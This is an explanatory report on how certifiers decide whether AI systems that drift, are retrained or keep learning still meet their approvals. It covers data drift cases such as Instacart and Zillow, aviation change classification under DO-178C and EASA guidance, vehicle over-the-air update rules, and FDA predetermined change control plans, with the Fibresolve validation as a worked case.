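# Research fields that can inform the reassessment of AI systems whose behaviour changes

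## What changes in an AI system after it has been assessed?

Most AI systems in use today are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers typically start with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and give it examples, such as photographs of skin lesions with a doctor's diagnosis of each. An algorithm compares the model's output with the diagnosis, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole data set. The engineers then stop adjusting the numbers and test the model on examples they had held back. If the results are good enough, they deploy the model, or put it to use on new cases. A deployed model doesn't learn from those cases unless its makers have set it up to do so. To update it, its owners retrain it by repeating the procedure with newer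 data, then replace the old version with the new one.

Around the time an AI system is deployed, an assessor checks the system and its provider against stated requirements and records the result, for instance in a certificate or an audit report. The assessor may work for the provider or for an independent firm. Lawmakers increasingly ask for such checks. The EU's AI Act provides for internal or external assessment of high-risk systems, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring decisions. Customers and regulators then rely on the result for months or years, during which it may no longer hold. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the tendency of an AI system to change after assessment, by accident, by update or by design.

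### What an assessment consists of

The vocabulary of assessment is older than its use on AI. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), an international standard that sets out this vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something meets specified requirements. It has four functions. In selection, the assessor plans which system to examine, against which requirements and by which procedures. In determination, the assessor gathers evidence through tests, inspections and audits. In review and attestation, the assessor considers that evidence and issues a statement of conformity if the decision is favourable. Surveillance repeats some of this work at intervals so that the statement stays valid. The 2020 edition also added the terms "expiry" and "restoration", which shows that its drafters expected some statements to lapse.

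Surveillance ought to detect changes in a system after certification, but it developed around differences between manufactured units. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, explains that certification programmes usually serve mass-produced goods. For example, a certification body approves a design for a radio transmitter and later takes samples from the maker or the market to check that newer units still conform. Software copies exactly, so differences between units are mostly not a concern for learned systems. However, the version in use may change between March and October, as may the cases it handles. Sampling more copies does not help detect either change.

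### Accident, update and design

The three origins of change that Brecker and colleagues distinguish differ in who knows that a change has happened.

Accidental changes are unintended and come without notice. Their causes include hidden flaws in the training data, new hardware and changes in the outside world. In one of the paper's examples, a system has wrongly learned to rely on lighting conditions as a predictor, so it goes wrong when the light changes, even though no one has touched the software.

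In an update, the owner deliberately changes the system by retraining the model, adding data, or extending the system to another region or part of the business. The owner knows the date of the change but is less certain of its outcome. In interviews, experts told Brecker and colleagues that extensions often failed and owners had to roll them back because the training data lacked local information, such as idioms for a translation model or a region's common diseases for a diagnostic model.

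Systems that keep learning in use are designed to change. A doctoral researcher described a face-recognition system that keeps learning so that it can identify new employees. If most of the faces it processes belong to white people, it may become better at recognising white people than people of colour, without anyone having chosen that outcome. The owner of such a system expects it to change but doesn't know when or how.

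### Inputs, right answers and the system itself

For a tester, the origin of a change matters less than which quantity has moved. Write *x* for a case that reaches the system, *y* for the right answer to it, and *f* for the model. A performance test estimates the average error

R = E[ loss( f(x), y ) ], with cases drawn from P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

P(x) describes which cases turn up, and P(y | x) describes the right answer in a given case. R can therefore get worse if the inputs change, if the relation between inputs and right answers changes, or if *f* changes. The word "drift" covers all three.

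A change in the inputs alone can make a model much less accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model which predicts whether a shop has an item in stock is right 95% of the time for everyday goods and 60% of the time for goods that people hoard. If everyday goods make up 90% of orders, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If orders then split evenly between the two groups, overall accuracy falls to 77.5%, even though the model and its accuracy within each group are unchanged. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the model gets cases wrong that it used to get right. For example, the same shop, brand and hour of the week that used to mean "in stock" may now mean "sold out".

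A change in the inputs can also be noticed sooner than a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. A monitor can compare this week's inputs with last year's without knowing any right answers. To detect a change in the relation, somebody has to collect right answers, which may come late.

Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that the American grocery delivery company's model for predicting the availability of items became steadily less accurate from mid-March 2020, after customers began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser and staple foods. A metric that the company used to evaluate the model fell from 93% to 61%. Two kinds of drift probably occurred at once, since customers ordered more scarce goods and goods that had always been in stock were more often missing from the shelves. A single accuracy figure cannot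 separate these effects. Delivery workers marked each item as found or not found, so Instacart soon learned whether its predictions were right. It retrained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks' worth, accepting a smaller sample to make it more recent, and recalculated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the metric had risen to about 85%.

Brecker and colleagues also use this case but describe it differently. They say the algorithm suggested replacements for missing products and had been assessed as reliable, and that its performance seems to have dropped for too long before anyone noticed. Vanian reports that the model predicted product availability, with a low score prompting the customer to pick a replacement, and that the falling metric alerted the engineers. Vanian mentions no outside assessment, so the case is good evidence of drift but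 weak evidence about certificates.

From 2018 the property website Zillow bought houses, renovated them and resold them, using an algorithm to help set its offers. It learned what a house was worth only when it sold it. Fortune (2022) dates the trouble to the spring of 2021, when an overheated market made prices harder for the algorithm to predict. On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down about $304 million on houses it had bought that summer for more than it now expected to get, and forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the next quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Brecker and colleagues classify this as model drift that the company detected late.

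That may be only part of the explanation. The court papers that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court, in a suit by investors, include a judge's summary of the complaint. According to the investors, Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started a programme called "Project Ketchup", under which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as seven percent. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut its contractors' pay, that many contractors then took on less work, and that Zillow ended up with a backlog of houses it could not sell. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company agreed in October 2026 to settle, subject to a court's approval, so a trial will probably never test these claims.

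If the investors are right, some of the loss came from a surcharge that people added on top of the model, and even a thorough retest of the model alone would not have detected it. An assessor has to decide what counts as "the system" before asking whether it has changed.

### What assessors are up against

Brecker and colleagues studied how these changes affect the people who assess AI systems. They held 25 interviews with 26 experts between August and November 2022. They chose people who encountered AI assessment in their jobs and had at least two years of professional experience. Fourteen were technical staff from industry, such as machine-learning engineers and data scientists, four were assessors, and eight were researchers at other institutions. The team coded the transcripts passage by passage, grouped the codes, and matched the groups to the ISO/IEC functions. They identified eight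 implications, of which the first three fall under determination, the next three under review and attestation, and the last two under surveillance.

1. Assessors find it hard to tell desired changes from undesired ones. Retraining may raise accuracy or lower it, and nobody can foresee which data points will matter. Monitoring tools exist, but the interviewees called them expensive and immature, and the tools discover a deviation only after it has occurred.
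2. Assessors can hardly test for outside changes that have not happened yet, because no data from that future exist. One auditor said that all one can do is watch the inputs between two measuring points.
3. Many models are hard to explain. An assessor who cannot see what a model relied on before retraining will struggle to see what it relies on afterwards.
4. Rare cases escape the first assessment. A data scientist told of a health system that measured people's steps to detect certain illnesses. It tested well, and then misjudged a person whose rare illness altered the way they moved. The developers at first suspected the device that sent the data.
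5. Human bias can come back. Developers remove a discriminating attribute and another variable carries the same information. A human reviewer may then wave the output through because it resembles the decisions of the past.
6. A statement of conformity for one region or organisation supports few conclusions about another.
7. Validity depends on users' input and on the surroundings as well as on the system.
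8. Self-learning systems change on purpose. A rule that calls for reassessment after each substantial change would have assessors at work continuously, and very often on the entire system, since the interviewees thought it insufficient to recheck only a part.

The fourth item does not quite fit a list about change, because in the rare illness example the model stayed the same and, as far as one can tell, so did the world. The flaw was there from the start, but the test sample was too small to show it. A rule that requires reassessment whenever something changes would not have applied here. Only continued observation of the system in use could have found the flaw.

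The study identifies problems but does not measure how often they occur. Only four of the 26 experts were assessors, so much of what it reports about assessors' difficulties comes from people who build or study AI systems. Most of the interviewees live and work in Europe, and 22 of the 25 interviews were in German, which limits how widely the findings apply, as the paper partly acknowledges. A more serious limit is that the interviews ended in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The experts mostly had in mind models that an organisation trains on its own data and then often refuses to retrain, for fear of making them worse. A company today may instead rent a language model that another firm hosts and revises. The provider's updates are then closer to accidents for the customer, who may hear of them late or not at all. Later work, such as repeated fairness audits of language models, comes nearer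 to that situation.

### "Valid for three years unless substantially changed"

The seventh implication undermines existing practice the most. A validity period is the time for which people may rely on an assessment result, and traditional schemes tie it to the system. Brecker and colleagues give the example of data protection certificates under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which they say last three years, with a yearly surveillance check, as long as the system does not change substantially.

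The assessor establishes that the error R is acceptable for the model *f* under the conditions on the day of the assessment. Afterwards, the scheme monitors *f*. But R also depends on P(x) and P(y | x), and checking that *f* is unchanged does not show whether either of these has changed. The owner of an unaltered model can therefore hold a valid certificate while the model fails the requirement it was certified against. One machine-learning engineer could not think of any use case in which the data would never change.

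Yearly surveillance narrows the gap but does not close it. If an abrupt change like Instacart's is equally likely on any day of the year, a yearly check finds it six months late on average. Monthly checks reduce the delay to about two weeks but require twelve times as many checks. Brecker and colleagues conclude that no fixed period suits all AI systems, and that assessors should set one for each system according to how fast its inputs deviate, how much harm a deviation would do, and what form the surveillance takes. They would let the owner of a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour skip reassessment to save money, but not the owner of a system used for hiring or credit, or of a robot that works beside people on an assembly line. These criteria are sensible, but assessors must still decide how many months each system's period should be.

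They also object to allowing frozen systems on the market as safe while keeping self-learning ones out, since frozen systems decay too. They seem right about decay, and Instacart's recovery through retraining supports the point. They also expect self-learning to make assessment results more reliable in most cases, which is harder to accept. The face-recognition system in their interviews becomes less fair as it adapts to the people in front of it, so a system can adapt well to new data and still stop meeting a requirement.

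*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, June 2026) focuses on the evidence about a system rather than the system itself. Srivastava and Sah write Conf(D | E) for the confidence that a decision D, such as keeping a system in use, is warranted on the evidence E. They would permit the decision only when Conf(D | E) > τ(D), where the threshold τ rises with the stakes. One property they ask of evidence is "temporal validity", which means that somebody has to renew it. In their hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced it through a randomised rollout that allows comparison with earlier care, logs every time a clinician overrules it, monitors for drift, and keeps records that an outsider can verify. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. If the patients change next year, the change should show up in Hospital A's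 records, but Hospital B will have only the old accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah leave the measurement of Conf to future work, so for now the inequality is only a way to frame the question. Their proposal does make clear that the means of reassessing a system have to be in place before anyone needs them.

### Where to look for methods

Brecker and colleagues end with research fields that could help, and nearly all of them lie within computer science. To define what an assessor should check, they look to work on requirements such as robustness and fairness, and to continual learning, the study of models that take in new data over time. For the checking they name the testing and verification of AI, data governance, and soft computing, a family of techniques such as fuzzy logic that could express how uncertain an assessment result is. For the period after the first assessment they suggest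 several more:

- anomaly detection and forecasting, to predict changes and estimate what they do to earlier results;
- classifier and ensemble selection, which picks among several models and could keep a system's evolution within bounds that leave its assessment intact;
- machine-learning operations, the tooling with which engineers deploy models and track their versions;
- labels that present assessment results to the public;
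- the certification of cloud services, where researchers have already built continuous assessment for software that changes all the time.

These fields supply tools such as drift detectors, which can raise an alarm, but somebody still has to decide how large a change calls for a new approval, who pays for the tests, how much loss of performance is tolerable, and what happens to the people who relied on the old result. These questions concern rules and institutions as much as algorithms, and other trades have long had to answer them under legal and commercial pressure.

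AI is one of many things that depend on outside conditions. An antibiotic loses its effect as bacteria become resistant, although the tablet is chemically the same as when it was approved. A bridge ages faster when lorries get heavier, and sound lending models have become unreliable in recessions. The paper goes too far when it treats this dependence as unique to AI and contrasts it with traditional systems, which it says evolve through planned and controlled changes. That contrast would be a reason not to look to other fields, but drug regulators, engineers and bank supervisors all work with approvals that can become outdated while the approved thing stays the same. Control engineers have also long studied machines that adjust themselves while running. Products that their makers keep altering are just as familiar outside computing. An aircraft type can stay in production for decades while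 its manufacturer changes the engines, wings and software, and each time somebody has to decide whether the old approval still covers the new machine.

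## How do aircraft and vehicle certifiers decide that a change needs fresh approval?

An aviation authority examines an aircraft's design and, if it meets the airworthiness rules, issues a type certificate that covers every aircraft of that design. Inspectors check separately that the factory builds the aircraft to that design. Car makers in Europe, Japan and many other countries go through a similar procedure, known as type approval or homologation. Both kinds of certificate refer to a fixed description of the product, so whenever the maker changes the design, someone has to decide whether the certificate still applies.

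Repeating the whole examination after every change would be very expensive and would discourage makers from fixing faults. Certifiers therefore try to trace the effects of a change, which engineers call change-impact analysis, and ask for new evidence only about what the change affects.

### Minor and major changes

European rules for aircraft design, and the nearly identical American ones, class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A company that the aviation authority has approved as a design organisation can usually approve a minor change itself, but a major change normally goes to the authority.

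Major changes come in three grades, which the American aerospace trade association, AIA (2022), lists as non-significant, significant and substantial. After a non-significant change, the maker may usually keep to the rules that applied when the type first received its certificate. After a significant one, it generally has to bring the changed areas up to today's rules. A substantial change is so extensive that the authority must investigate nearly the whole design again and issue a new type certificate. (The EU AI Act's "substantial modification" sounds similar but sets a much lower threshold.)

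Under the association's preferred method, the maker also lists "affected areas", which are parts it does not propose to change but that may behave differently afterwards. For example, a heavier engine puts new loads on an unaltered wing.

### Tracing a change in software

American and European authorities both accept the DO-178C standard for airborne software. It grades software by the worst outcome a failure could contribute to, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). The more severe that outcome, the more the developer has to prove.

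The standard makes impact analysis possible by requiring traceability. The developer links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so an engineer can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. The developer also measures how much of the code the tests execute. Unexecuted code suggests that a test is missing or that the code serves no requirement.

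Suppose a maker alters the routine that converts fuel measurements into remaining flight time. With invented numbers, the analysis would go like this:

1. Describe the change. A comparison of the two versions shows 30 altered lines in one routine.
2. Trace what it touches. The links lead from that routine to two requirements and 14 tests. The engineer also checks for indirect effects, such as whether the routine now runs more slowly or passes a different value to the low-fuel warning.
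3. Classify it. If the displayed time can differ enough to alter what the crew does, the change is major. If the edit only removes a duplicated calculation, it is probably minor.
4. Redo the affected evidence. The developer reviews the new lines, reruns the 14 tests and those for the low-fuel warning, and keeps everything else.

*Order 8110.49* (2003) set out how staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should evaluate changes to approved software. The FAA also considers how developers work. A later circular, *AC 20-115D*, lets some developers keep software processes that the authority accepted on an earlier project if, among other conditions, an analysis shows that neither the processes nor the development environment has changed significantly.

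A short edit can have a large effect. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending a type certificate from the 1960s. During development, Boeing increased how far a flight-control function called MCAS could move the horizontal tail in each activation, from a maximum of 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. MCAS later contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the process for changed aircraft did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors. The rule already required certifiers to consider a change's effects, so the weakness lay in how people traced them.

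### Approving the maker's update process

Cars now receive software over the air, sometimes every few weeks, and no authority could examine each release beforehand. Under UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, the authority therefore approves the manufacturer's process for managing updates. An assessor audits this "software update management system", and the certificate lasts at most three years. The authority also checks that the vehicle rejects tampered software and stays safe if an over-the-air update fails.

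For each update, the maker has to record the software versions before and after, identify the vehicles that will receive it, and check which other systems depend on the one being changed. It must then assess whether the update affects any characteristic covered by the vehicle's type approval, or adds a function the vehicle lacked when it was approved. If so, the maker applies for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can release the update without applying.

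The regulation also introduces an identifier for the software relevant to each approval. For steering, covered by UN Regulation 79, this is the R79SWIN. The maker must change the identifier when a modification leads to an extended or new approval, and an inspector can read it from the car and compare it with the records. A similar identifier would help customers who use a provider's language model to notice updates, though it would not reveal drift in the conditions around an unchanged model. The scheme also relies on the maker to judge whether an update affects approved characteristics, and a maker with a release deadline has an incentive to decide that it doesn't.

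Security certifiers make more of the decision themselves. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls, a laboratory examines one specific version of a product. When the product changes, a procedure called assurance continuity begins with an impact analysis report. The developer describes the changes, identifies and updates the original evidence they affect, and argues that their overall effect is minor or major. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate without another laboratory evaluation. A major change goes back to the laboratory, which reuses the earlier results that still hold.

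An extension of this kind doesn't show that the product resists attacks invented since the original evaluation. The EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria therefore adds a separate "re-assessment", in which a laboratory examines an unchanged product against current threats. Makers of learned systems could use the same idea to reassess a system when the world around it has changed, even if the system hasn't.

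### A runway detector with 5% more images

Now take a neural network that marks the runway in camera images during an approach. Its maker trained it on 200,000 images. Pilots report that it often misses runways covered in snow, so the maker adds 10,000 images of snowy runways, or 5%, and retrains. (These figures, and the test results below, are invented.)

A maker that has kept good records can describe the change in the data exactly. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to keep such records by using version control for the data sets and the tools that processed them.

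The change in the network is another matter. With the new images included, the average error that training reduces by adjusting the network's numbers, or weights, *w*, becomes

L_new(w) = (200,000/210,000) · L_old(w) + (10,000/210,000) · L_snow(w) ≈ 0.952 · L_old(w) + 0.048 · L_snow(w).

Each training step adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L_new. At the old solution, L_old is nearly flat, so it has little effect on the weights. L_snow generally isn't flat there, and its slope involves almost all the weights. If the maker continues training from the old network, nearly every weight therefore moves a little. If the maker starts again from random numbers, the new weights may bear no resemblance to the old ones, even without any new images.

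A comparison of the two versions thus shows that millions of weights have changed, but a developer cannot trace any of them to a requirement because weights have no meaning that a person can read. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes this problem from the viewpoint of engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise does not help either, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

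Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, trace the difficulty further back, to what they call the "semantic gap". Classical safety engineering starts from a specification that states what output each input should produce, then assigns each requirement to some part of the system. Developers mostly use machine learning where nobody can write such a specification. For example, nobody can list the pixel patterns that make up a runway. The network also has no separate part for handling rain at night, so training it on images of snow can also change how it handles rain at night.

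The analysis therefore cannot get past the second step, and classification becomes arbitrary, because the change looks minor when measured by its data (5%) and major when measured by its weights (close to 100%). A certifier cannot predict from either number what will happen on the next approach. The cautious course is to treat all the evidence as affected and redo it, but then the impact analysis has saved no work.

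### What EASA lets a maker reuse

EASA's concept paper comes close to this cautious approach. Its section on previously developed models closely follows the part of DO-178C on previously developed software. That part of DO-178C begins with modifications to the software, but the concept paper has only a one-line note there, saying that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted". This seems to mean that EASA offers no shortcut for altering a trained model.

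The paper does grade four other kinds of change. Many of its requirements refer to the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this domain as the conditions under which the learned component must work as expected. For the runway detector, these might include visibility, time of day, distance and the state of the runway surface.

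| Change | EASA's example | What the maker can mostly reuse | What it must mostly redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Data quality requirements, architecture | Boundaries of the operating conditions, data collection and labelling, performance tests |
| Application | A model that detects aircraft now has to detect drones | Very little | Nearly everything |
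| Development environment | The maker moves to a newer version of its machine-learning framework | Operating conditions, data sets | Training, verification of the model, implementation |
| Inference platform | The model runs on new hardware | Data sets, training evidence | Implementation and tests on the new hardware |

Whatever the change, the maker must also confirm again that its data sets were suitable and its verification complete.

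EASA does not judge a change by the size of the edit. If the maker moves to a newer version of the framework, EASA requires all the training evidence again, even if the images stay the same. The snowy runways would require both new data and new training, so the maker could reuse little besides the system's requirements and overall design. Adapting a model to a related task by further training, known as transfer learning, takes no less work, since nearly all of EASA's objectives apply again.

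### Classing a change by its effect

The alternative is to classify a change by its effect on the AI system's behaviour and operating conditions, regardless of how many weights changed. Aircraft rules already use this principle by defining a minor change as one with no appreciable effect, but applying it to AI systems would require new measurements.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the standard being prepared for learned systems puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, its expected error, its level of confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. The list is for first approvals, but an assessor could measure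 the same characteristics in the old and new versions of a model and compare them.

In the runway example, the assessor would first run both versions on the same images. Suppose the old version misses 400 of 20,000 test images and the new one misses 360. The overall miss rate falls from 2.0% to 1.8%, but an image-by-image comparison shows that the new version fixes 140 of the old misses and introduces 100 others. Sixty of the new misses are among the 1,000 images of wet runways at night, where total misses rise from 20 (2%) to 75 (7.5%), so the change is not minor for pilots landing in those conditions.

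The assessor has to divide the operating conditions finely enough to find such cases. EASA expects performance tests to cover every pair of operating parameters, so darkness combined with a wet surface would get its own result. With 12 parameters in four bands each, there are 66 pairs and 66 × 16 = 1,056 combinations. Some will be rare. If the test set had only 40 images of wet runways at night, the assessor would expect about one miss from the old version and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

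Miss rates are not the only thing that can shift:

- Behaviour outside the intended conditions may change. A network that has learned to accept pale strips with little contrast might start to mark a frozen canal as a runway.
- EASA wants a system to indicate how confident it is in its output and to monitor that confidence. If the retrained network is equally accurate but more confident, a monitor with the old threshold will let more of its errors through.
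- Errors may bunch together. The rest of the system might tolerate one missed frame but not ten in a row, and an average miss rate does not distinguish the two.

Operating conditions need to be measured separately. The concept paper calls for systems that can check whether their inputs stay within the specified boundaries, in both range and distribution. Distribution matters because an airport can become foggier while each day's fog stays within the permitted range. Such drift could be a major change if classified by its effect, but it would not trigger certification rules that apply only when the maker proposes a change.

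Classifying a change by its effect loses one advantage of impact analysis. An engineer can classify a change to ordinary software before deciding which tests to run, but an assessor has to test a retrained network in order to classify the change. The loss is limited because running 20,000 stored images through two networks takes little compute, although collecting and labelling images of rare conditions is expensive, as is flight testing. The maker also cannot keep using the same test images to choose between versions, or it will end up with a network that suits those images in particular.

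The aircraft rules give no figure for how large an effect must be to count as "appreciable", so someone must still decide. A rise from 2% to 7.5% surely counts, but a rise to 2.3% might not. EASA's concept paper says that certifiers may need new guidance on telling major from minor changes in AI-based designs.

### The rules in 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published its first formal proposal, a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU AI Act. The proposal sets up a generic framework, which EASA planned to apply to each area of aviation in a second proposal in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Guidance on classifying changes to aircraft would fit better in the second proposal, because the existing rule on minor and major changes is part of the aircraft design regulations.

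In June 2026 EASA also published a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates and includes change management in the evidence for introducing them, but it gives no scale for grading an update.

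The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a committee to write it in 2019. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

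The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. It will go only up to level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That seems to leave no intermediate status for a qualified model after slight retraining.

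Meanwhile, authorities have handled projects case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose a function of low criticality (level D), and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network met existing rules. The FAA's roadmap restricts such early approvals to models that do not change after deployment.

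This is a reasonable way to begin, since a fixed model is easier to examine and the authorities have little experience. But it makes corrections expensive. The maker of the runway detector knows its network misses snowy runways and has the images to improve it. If retraining means repeating most of the original approval, the maker may well leave the old version in service and tell pilots not to rely on it in snow.

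## How do medical regulators approve changes in advance?

Medical regulators can approve a planned change before the maker builds it, whereas a certifier who classifies a change by its effect has to wait until the maker has built and tested the new version. When a maker first applies for approval, it can describe a future change and the tests the changed product will have to pass. The regulator approves the product and the plan together, and if the new version passes the tests, the maker can release it without asking again.

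Drug regulators did something similar first. The maker of an approved drug may want to move production to another factory or replace a purification step, and either could alter the drug. Since the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let makers file a "comparability protocol", which describes a planned manufacturing change, the tests that will compare the drug before and after it, and the results required to pass. A change that follows an approved protocol usually needs a less demanding report to the FDA than it otherwise would. The EU has a similar arrangement.

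Chemists can measure a drug's strength and purity and know roughly what each should be. Nobody has an equivalent list of properties for a learned system, so a plan for changing the system depends more on the choice of tests.

### What FDA approves

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker normally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For most AI devices, this is a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

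In 2019 FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and in 2022 Congress gave it a legal basis. In December 2024 FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. A plan still has three parts.

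The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will apply the updates automatically, and whether all devices will get the same version or versions will differ, for example between hospitals. FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves, but suggests that makers limit how much those updates can change the device.

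The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The maker must keep the test data separate from the training data and set the measures, pass marks and statistical tests in advance. It compares each new version with the previous version and the original, which helps prevent bio-creep, the gradual loss of quality when each version can be slightly worse than the one before. If a new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, which leaves some room for judgement.

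The third part is an impact assessment, in which the maker compares the device after each change with the unmodified device, discusses the risks (including bias), and considers how the changes affect one another and their cumulative effect. The history of the Boeing 737 MAX shows why the cumulative effect matters.

FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for a plan: better performance after retraining on new data, new or additional inputs (such as another make of scanner or the patient's age), and some changes in use, such as better support for a group of patients about whom the maker previously had too little data. All of them must stay within the device's intended use. FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

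| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity still within a set margin of the original device | A claim that the monitor predicts instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
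| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the ventilator example, the plan lists the change, but the maker loses the exemption because it can't follow the agreed method. If a maker departs from its plan, FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and could seize it. A maker that wants to change the plan itself will usually also need a new submission.

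If a maker files a 510(k) that relies on similarity to a device with a plan, it must compare its product with the version of that device that FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. An update made under the plan therefore can't serve as a baseline for other devices until FDA has reviewed it in a later submission.

### An update to Fibresolve

IMVARIA, a company in Berkeley, California, makes Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) from CT scans. IPF scars the lungs and is hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases, so some patients need a surgical biopsy, which is risky. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve in 2024, together with a PCCP. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version and the test IMVARIA used to compare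 the two.

Version 1 is a neural network that uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network with a different design that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. The software combines the outputs of the two networks, but uses version 1 alone if any of the extra information is missing. This is a very large change in terms of the number of weights added, but its effect was small, since the two versions gave the same answer for 290 of 300 patients.

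Those 300 patients came from two US centres and had already been part of the study that supported version 1's authorisation. The cohort was "locked", so the developers could not alter it, and they trained both versions on other patients. In the cohort, 83 patients had IPF and 217 did not. Sensitivity is the share of the 83 that the software flagged, and specificity is the share of the 217 that it did not flag.

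| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points, which is the largest loss of performance that a new version may show and still count as no worse than the old one. The team drew 3,000 random samples from the 300 patients, allowing repeats within each sample, and calculated the difference between the versions in each one to get the intervals in the table. Version 2 would have failed if either interval had extended below −10, but the lower ends were −1.2 and −0.5, so it passed easily.

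The results don't clearly show that version 2 is better. Both intervals include zero, and version 2 found only three more IPF cases than version 1. On the thin-slice scans that IMVARIA mainly designed the software for, version 2 found 23 of 40 IPF cases and version 1 found 22. Across the whole cohort, the published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8%, so the extra information did not help detect the early cases that are hardest to diagnose.

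A margin of 10 points is very wide for a test with a sensitivity of 41%. A version that lost almost 10 points would miss nearly a quarter of the patients whom version 1 identifies, but it could still pass if there were enough data to show that the loss was under 10 points. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. On the full cohort that interval ran from 31.0% to 51.7%, and its lower end is 10 points below the estimate. This seems a poor way to choose a margin, because a less certain estimate gives a wider margin. With four times as many IPF patients in the original study, the interval would have been about half as wide and the margin about 5 points. A margin ought to depend on how many missed diagnoses doctors and patients would accept in exchange for the benefits of the update.

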